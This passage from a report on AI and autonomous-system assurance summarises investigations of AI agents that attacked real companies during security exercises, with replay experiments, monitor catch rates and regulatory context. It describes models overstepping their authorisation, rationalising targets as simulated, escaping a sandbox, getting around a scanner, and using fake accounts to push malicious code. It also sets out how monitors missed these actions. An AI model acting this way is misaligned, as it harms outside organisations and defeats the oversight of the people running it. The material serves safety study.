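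The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did in each run) and found three incidents. It missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

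Finding all four known incidents again was a useful test of the wider search. But by the binomial calculation, four successes in four attempts show with 95% confidence only that the search finds at least 47% of such incidents. Even that figure may be too high, because the engineers already knew what these four looked like.

### Changing one factor at a time

To find out why the models went ahead, Anthropic restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts, changed what they had just read, and counted how often they still took the harmful action. The company calls this method resampling and used it for the first three incidents. It has examined the Opus 4.6 case less closely.

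Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that the target was a real company. Anthropic therefore tested whether the model would stop when given more evidence that the company was real, and whether it would stop when given evidence that it lacked permission.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
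| Added a banner on the company's system prohibiting access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The missing consideration was whether the model had authorisation. When Anthropic asked, the model answered "yes" in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

Evidence that the target was real mattered more for the internal research model. In the original run, the model stopped when it recognised a company's name. When the investigators replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, it stopped every time.

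If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the probability that a run had stopped would pass 50% after about 120 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

When the instructions let the same model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up far more readily, quitting in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. A working way to stop would take little effort to add to any agent's set-up.

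Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. When Anthropic added signs of a real system at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still continued in about 45%, as before. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

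Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The original run had more than 1,800 actions. If instructions lose their effect on other agents this fast, a refund policy stated once at the start of a long session may have little influence by the end. Repeating the relevant rule before each payment could help.

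These experiments have weaknesses. The replays start partway through a run, so a model may just be continuing behaviour already in its transcript. A Claude model simulated the replies of outside systems in the longer replays, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which is reasonable because a lenient grader would tend to be lenient in both conditions.

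### Why Anthropic revised its explanation

In its July account, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intended. The models had been told in their instructions that they could not reach the internet, and in their reasoning they repeatedly called it a simulation. On this reading, they attacked real systems because of a false belief that they held "arguably reasonably".

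By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had identified two alignment problems in addition to the security failure. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

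The replays are the best reason for the change. If a false belief had driven Mythos 5 to attack, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less often, but this happened only when the evidence was beyond doubt. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original had received, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the original had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

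Mythos 5's answers to questions were no more dependable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the investigators told it the answer would be private. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs that it represented the systems as real while the model wrote that they were simulated. But the tools for interpreting that activity can produce false explanations, and the company treats the result as inconclusive.

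The July account described it as somewhat encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. Anthropic had warned against reading much into isolated cases, and replays of that moment supported the warning, because the model usually carried on.

Part of the July explanation still holds. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. The misconfiguration allowed the models' actions to reach real organisations, and the replays help explain why the models attempted those actions.

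### Re-enactments with newer models

Replaying old transcripts is a poor test of a new model because the new model has to continue from another model's actions. Anthropic therefore built new simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person.

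| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic emphasises that its two newest models in the comparison, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was an outlier, and the newer models did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company four times. A model with a rate near 30% might still have behaved badly in the original incidents.

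The newer models improved more clearly in another set of exercises, which used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These exercises also show that the problem can occur when a model isn't asked to hack.

These percentages don't estimate how often harm would occur in use, because the automated auditor that ran the exercises actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly stated that the environment or the people in it were fake. Recognising the test seems to have made the models behave worse here, whereas the earlier concern was that it makes them behave better. Recognition can therefore bias a measured rate in either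 direction.

### Which safeguards would have acted

Anthropic ran the first three transcripts through safeguards that had been off or did not exist at the time.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code's automatic check on each action | 66% of actions blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
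| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% of attack actions flagged |

The classifiers' perfect result overstates their usefulness here, because they don't distinguish an authorised exercise from an attack on a stranger. They triggered on the instructions, since the task was to attack a computer, and they flagged many actions before the models had reached the internet. They can keep the public from using Claude for such attacks, but testers turn them off because they can't make this distinction.

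The check on each action is closer to the filtering layer that a working agent would have. It would probably have prevented the harm Opus 4.7 caused, since that model generally left the real target alone after being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The check mostly failed with the research model, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the check was instructed to permit.

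The monitor that reviews transcripts would have missed the worst incident because it treated the environment as simulated, as Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to 50%. The research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which flagged that incident only after the model had written about the harm. A shop whose judge reads the refund agent's explanations might therefore run the judge both with and without them, and have a person review cases where the verdicts differ.

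Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors, which halt a run when a model probes its sandbox, reliably catch these incidents. This is encouraging, but catching incidents the designers had never seen would be stronger evidence.

### What the audits had missed

Anthropic states that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no solution within scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now includes such exercises in its standard tests. Anthropic expects that other tests of this kind are still missing. A single incident is enough to expose one such gap, but not to establish how many remain.

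Anthropic had less success finding a cause in training. It found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure at impossible tasks. Staff found the version without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. Alignment tests had shown a small decline, but it was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so nobody could tell whether it was real.

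In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider set of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This result supports the company's view that dropping the exercises was a mistake, though it doesn't show that including them would have prevented the incident.

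### Outside investigators

A company that investigates its own model chooses which transcripts to examine and how to describe them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with that investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the break-in by OpenAI's models, in which several agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section based on the report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but requested no redactions.

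A separate incident provides the closest outside check on the September findings. In 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most severe case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so a mistaken statement that they had none can't explain this incident.

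Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Both findings support Anthropic's revised explanation. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. The team recommends that testers count harmful actions in a simulation as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

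According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

For the institute's incident, unlike most, the total number of runs is also known, so a rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 36%). This rate applies to a single challenge with open internet access and no cyber safeguards.

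Anthropic's first search found six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate isn't useful because the total includes every run in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and most of these may never have combined an open connection with a task that the model couldn't complete. As with the school buses, investigators would have to count how often that situation arose to get a useful rate.

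### OpenAI's long-running model

The Anthropic models failed in artificial exercises. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during ordinary work, when staff had limited, monitored use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, staff told the model to post the results of a programming contest only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. A test using those models could have passed every time without showing whether the sandbox was secure, because none of them had kept trying long enough to find the weakness.

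In another case, a scanner blocked the model, and the model got around it and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, as with a run of small refunds to one account.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, which had been a weakness.
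- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. When it published the account several weeks later, in July 2026, it had not seen any serious circumvention.

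This replay is better evidence than a promise to improve, but it is hard to weigh because OpenAI doesn't state how many situations it replayed or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat an action each time and that the reconstructed environments were imperfect. The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, and it did no damage because it timed out.

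The replays test whether the system now handles failures that OpenAI already knew about. For unknown failures, the company relies on continued monitoring and the ability to pause again. That seems sensible, since its original tests missed failures it didn't know to look for, but several weeks of limited use without incident is a short record.

### Testing whether a recall worked

The seven Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes on one day may all have done so for the same reason, such as a closure missing from their map. If so, the seven entries count as one event when estimating a failure rate. To check whether a repair works, engineers can replay the cars' recordings through the repaired software and vary the cones, signs, lighting and map one at a time. A car that handles that closure may still fail at one with a different layout, so engineers also need to test the repair at closures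 they did not use to design it.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that the company identified a fault and committed to fixing it. Checking whether the fix worked requires counting how often the cars repeat the error around school buses afterward.

With the earlier invented figures (2% of stopped buses wrongly passed, one stopped bus every 5,000 miles), there would still be a 5% chance of 149 correct stops in a row if the repair were ineffective. A clean run of 149 stops, over about 745,000 miles, would therefore show that the repair had probably had some effect. To support the claim that the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, the fleet would need about 3,000 clean encounters, or 15 million miles. A large fleet can drive that far fairly quickly, but miles driven during the summer holidays would include very few encounters. A single new violation would be enough to show that the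 repair was incomplete.

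## Independent audits and assurance cases

A company might support its claim that a recall worked with replays of old recordings, a count of correct stops at school buses, and a log of the software change. None of these is enough alone, so the company has to argue that together they support the claim. An assurance case puts that argument in writing so that outsiders can examine it. An auditor may then read the case, inspect the company, or test the system itself.

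The pieces of evidence usually concern different parts of a system. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a strong benchmark score for one model does not show that the whole system behaves correctly, and even a proved property of a model is useful in practice only once engineers connect it to the system's requirements. The paper recommends writing a contract for each connection, listing what a component assumes and what its output should satisfy. For the drone's height estimator, the contract could specify metres above the launch pad, a maximum age of 0.1 seconds, and a signal that means "no trustworthy value". With such a contract for order totals, a shop could have tested the totals against a written unit when they switched to cents.

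### An assurance case for the altitude limit

The top claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. For the delivery drone, it could be that the drone goes below 10 metres between take-off and landing on at most 1 flight in 1,000. The context is daylight, wind up to 10 metres per second, no ice, parcels up to 2 kilograms, one town, and listed versions of the hardware and software.

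The drone can break the limit if a command bypasses the filter, if the filter decides wrongly, or if the filter's data or braking model is wrong. The assurance case includes evidence against each of these failures, along with results from flights of the complete drone in case the engineers have missed another. It also includes a justification for the chosen limit.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
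|---|---|---|---|
| Every motor command passes through the filter | Attempts to reach the motors by each known route, including maintenance mode | The list of routes is complete | A motor command with no matching entry in the filter's log |
| The filter brakes in time if its data and model are right | Mathematical proof | The installed software matches the proved design | A drop below 10 metres despite correct data and normal braking |
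| The height reading and braking model are right | 300 flights compared with a ground instrument, plus braking tests | The drone can always brake at 3 metres per second squared | A stop from 3 metres per second that takes more than 2 metres |
| The complete drone keeps to the limit | 3,000 flights without a violation | Customers' flights have the same mix of conditions | Four violations in the next 1,000 flights |
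| The limit keeps the drone clear of people and roofs | Survey of the ground and buildings on its routes | Nobody has since built anything taller | A crane or new roof in the flight path |

The last column lists defeaters, observations that would give people a reason to withdraw a claim. Engineers should choose them before the flights begin. The 2-metre figure is the drone's predicted stopping distance of 1.5 metres plus its half-metre margin. The four-violation figure comes from the top claim, because a drone that broke the limit on exactly 1 flight in 1,000 would have only about a 2% chance of doing so four or more times in 1,000 flights.

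A single violation wouldn't refute a claim that allows 1 in 1,000. It would still deserve investigation, since the log might contain a command that bypassed the filter, which would disprove the first supporting claim.

### How cold weather breaks one branch

With the cold battery described earlier, the drone takes 2.25 metres to stop, so the claim about the braking model is false on cold days. The proof depends on that claim, so it no longer supports the top claim on those days. The survey of roofs and the evidence that every command reaches the filter are unaffected. The 3,000 flights are weak evidence about winter if few of them were on cold mornings.

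The operator could narrow the context by banning flights with a cold battery. This restriction would leave most of the evidence usable but add a claim that the drone can measure its battery's temperature and block takeoff if it is too cold.

The other repair is to assume the weaker braking all year, as a robust filter does. Engineers then have to repeat the calculation with the new figure. They also have to decide whether the 3,000 flights still count as evidence, because the drone now brakes earlier and flies differently near its limit. A repair to one branch of the case can therefore weaken another, and the written case helps engineers see which branches a repair affects.

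### Revising a case from field records

Engineers would learn of the battery problem sooner if they added each day's flights to the evidence. Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS, which keeps a separate failure record for each situation, to supply such updates. It assesses one component at a time and provides results for an assurance case, but doesn't build the case itself.

For each situation, the method divides its opinion of a component into belief that it works, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, these are:

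- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

If engineers have no prior reason to expect success or failure, they estimate the success rate by adding half the uncertainty to the belief. With no data, the uncertainty is 1, so the estimate is 50%.

Suppose the drone fleet records whether each stop was within the distance its braking model predicted. In warm weather all 398 stops were, which gives an estimate of 99.75% with an uncertainty of 0.5%. In cold weather only 5 of 8 were, which gives 60% with an uncertainty of 20%. Pooling all 406 stops would give 99.0% and hide the poor cold-weather result. If 40% of winter flights are in cold weather, the winter estimate is 0.6 × 99.75% + 0.4 × 60%, or about 84%. The operator could then suspend cold-weather flights and order more braking tests.

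Sometimes the drone's sensors can't determine which situation it is in. If a failure occurs when the thermometer reading indicates an 80% chance that the battery is cold, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the cold record and 0.2 to the warm one.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on a network that finds people in images from car cameras. The network found 65% of 24,650 people overall and 65% of those in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22, giving an estimated success rate of 25%. They treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use, but it also seems to be strong evidence that the network performs worse in those conditions. If detections were independent, a network with a 65% success rate would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 tries. Detections of people in the same foggy image are not independent, so more data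 would help.

The method never discounts old evidence, which is a weakness for a drone fleet. If the fleet had 1,000 good stops on record and its ageing batteries then caused 10 failures in the next 20 stops, the estimate would still be 98.9%. Wrong labels can also distort the estimate. When the team deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy category, even small amounts made the network look noticeably better in fog. Like any record divided by situation, the method also misses conditions that nobody defined, such as battery age.

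These results come from a stored set of images and a small simulation. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work. People would still have to decide how low an estimate must fall before the operator withdraws a claim.

### Four kinds of audit

An audit can mean anything from reading a report to months of inspection. The refund agent makes the differences easy to see.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor does at the shop | What it can establish about realised behaviour | What it can miss |
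|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads the assurance case and the test reports | Whether the reported results support the claims, if the reports are accurate | Anything the shop left out |
| Process audit | Interviews staff and checks, for example, that they tested the agent after every update | Whether the shop would probably notice and repair a fault | A procedure that staff follow faithfully but that doesn't work |
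| Test with system access | Attempts forbidden refunds through every payment route it can find | How this version behaved in these attempts | Other conditions and later versions |
| Continuing inspection | Reviews a random sample of payments every month and receives incident reports | Whether behaviour changes with the seasons, customers and updates | Payments missing from the records, and violations that reviewers don't recognise |

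Only the last two involve observing the system. A document review can still be valuable, because a gap in an argument is often visible on paper. A careful reader who had never seen the drone could ask how many of its 3,000 flights took place in the cold.

The records an auditor can access determine what the auditor can discover. Suppose 6% of the shop's payments go out through an old tool that bypasses the refund check. An auditor who samples payments from the check's own log will find that the check examined every one. An auditor who picks 50 payments at random from the bank's records has a 95% chance of including at least one that bypassed it. The second auditor needs no more skill or time than the first, but does need access to records that the check did not produce.

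Access also includes time on site. METR, which investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, initially planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes METR's explanation that OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. The extra visits addressed limitations in the data behind earlier drafts, but they required OpenAI's consent.

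Audits vary in how independent they are. Companies run their own adversarial audits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes these audits, fixed tests for known risks, and monitoring during training and deployment, and it discusses the shortcomings of each. A company's own staff usually have the best access and the strongest reasons to hope for a good result. An outside auditor has less to gain from a pass but may depend on the company for payment, data, and permission to publish, as METR did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report.

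A company can truthfully advertise an audit that covered very little, so an audit report should list the versions, routes and conditions it covers, as the assurance case does. If an auditor tests the refund agent only in English and with one language model, the result doesn't extend to customers who write in French or to the model that replaces it next month.

### What audits have found, and whether auditors agree

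In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents had several gaps that could have let agents go unmonitored, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that statement.

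A confirmed gap in monitoring is easier to interpret than a clean audit. One such gap refutes a claim that monitoring is complete, however the auditor found it. A clean audit may mean that the system is sound or that the auditor looked in the wrong places.

An audit that finds no faults is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults auditors usually miss, and there is very little published evidence on this for AI systems. Some indirect evidence comes from Im's study of customer-service agents, in which two human judges still disagreed about policy compliance in roughly a quarter of runs after settling their criteria. They were judging short conversations against a fixed policy, while an auditor of a whole company has to make many more judgements with less guidance.

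A company could estimate how many faults its auditors miss by having two of them examine the same system separately. Suppose the first finds 8 faults and the second finds 6, and 4 of these are the same, so they have found 10 in total. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 12, and 2 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the auditors work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Faults that are hard for one auditor to find are usually hard for the other too, so the real number is probably higher. Planting a few known faults before the audit avoids part of this problem, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

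### Rules in late 2026

Regulators increasingly want evidence before a system enters service, reports while people use it, and some control over updates. The details differ by industry:

| Rules | Before release | During use | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft UN rules for driverless vehicles | Safety case, safety management system and tests | Reports of critical and significant occurrences, and a data recorder in each vehicle | Thresholds for updates still under discussion |
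| UL 4600, a voluntary American standard | Safety case and independent assessment | Measurements that track whether each claim still holds | Revision of the affected parts of the case |
| EU rules for higher-risk drone operations | Risk assessment and permission from the national authority | Reports of serious occurrences within 72 hours | New permission if the operation changes significantly |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations and measures against serious risks, but no licence | Reports of serious incidents without undue delay | Up-to-date technical documentation |

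The UN forum's June 2026 decision on driverless vehicles covered two texts with different legal effects. One is a global technical regulation, which each participating country has to implement through its own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote. The other, still a draft, is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Those countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 in those that have not objected or opted out.

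The UNECE's draft global regulation on automated driving systems requires a manufacturer to submit claims, arguments and evidence that its system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules also cover the test environment in which the manufacturer qualified the system, according to the US government's summary in the Federal Register. This could expose problems like the faulty starting positions in Kushwaha and Biron's simulator.

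The rules on updates are less settled. In May 2026, a working document listed by GlobalAutoRegs left for further work system updates, their thresholds, and the practical side of in-service monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments in October on safety management and in-service reporting, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would matter for a faulty update, which can reach every car on the same day.

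The EU already requires approval of the driving system in fully automated vehicles, without waiting for the UN. Its 2022 regulation (consolidated version, March 2026) covers safety management, validation, and the reporting of data from vehicles in use. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA relies on crash reports and recalls.

UL 4600 is the standard that best fits the drone's assurance case. Under it, the company has to write a safety case and attach safety performance indicators to its claims, but doesn't have to complete a set number of test miles or reach a pass mark for driving. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as "no stop from 3 metres per second takes more than 2 metres". If the fleet crosses the threshold, the company has to revisit the claim even if nobody was hurt. The company therefore checks for the defeaters in the table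 during daily operation.

Authorities have long certified aircraft designs before service and approved later changes. For many drone flights, the EU instead authorises the operation, which means a particular drone flying particular routes under specified precautions. Moving the delivery drone to a coastal town could therefore require a new risk assessment even if its hardware and software stayed the same. When evidence depends on operating conditions, authorising the operation suits it better than certifying the machine alone.

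The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need any authority's approval before releasing a model.

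These duties fall on the company that provides the model. A developer could meet all of them even if a shop using its model has a refund check that misses half the payments. The shop can use the model's documentation as evidence only about the shaping layer.

Some companies report more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Because the framework is voluntary, the company decides which cases to report. Fewer reports would therefore not necessarily mean that its models behaved better.

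The rules also require evidence that earlier tests still apply, a problem researchers have hardly begun to study. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems. It classified 105 as behavioural evaluation and only 14 as validity over time, which includes drift and updates. One person screened the papers, and the counts measure the quantity of research, not its quality. But the imbalance is large, and companies that must provide this evidence have few methods to choose from.

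### Confirmation bias

The main advantage of an assurance case is that it shows each step between the evidence and the claim. Reviewers can read a folder of test reports without noticing that the tests used a different battery from the deployed system. In an assurance case, engineers have to state their assumption that the test results still apply, and a critic can then challenge it. A case can also combine proof, trials and monitoring, which is useful for new kinds of system that older checklists don't fit.

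Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The drone's engineers might stop searching once they had filled every cell in the table, and an auditor who saw a neat table could conclude that they had been thorough.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser had signed off the work without checking it properly.

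Leveson's remedy is to analyse how the system could cause harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly starts from a harmful outcome, AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, and examines whether agents inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to bring it about. The drone's engineers could start with a drone 8 metres above a playground and work out every way it might have got there. They would probably think of a cold battery sooner than if they had started with the proof.

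A related method, eliminative argumentation, measures progress by the doubts that engineers have ruled out. If reviewers list 12 reasons why the drone might break its limit and the evidence rules out 9, the other 3 stay in the case as open problems. But reviewers can't list doubts they haven't thought of. Anthropic's audits before release had no exercise that combined an impossible task with conflicting signs about whether the situation was real, and a list drawn up by the same staff would probably have missed that combination too. This is a good reason to have outsiders add to the list, and to pay them for finding problems rather than for finishing the review.

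Some researchers propose calculating a single number for confidence in the whole case. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) showed that proposed methods can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice. CUBICS's numbers are better supported because they come from counted successes and failures of one component, whereas engineers have no comparable count for estimating the probability that they forgot a route to the motors.
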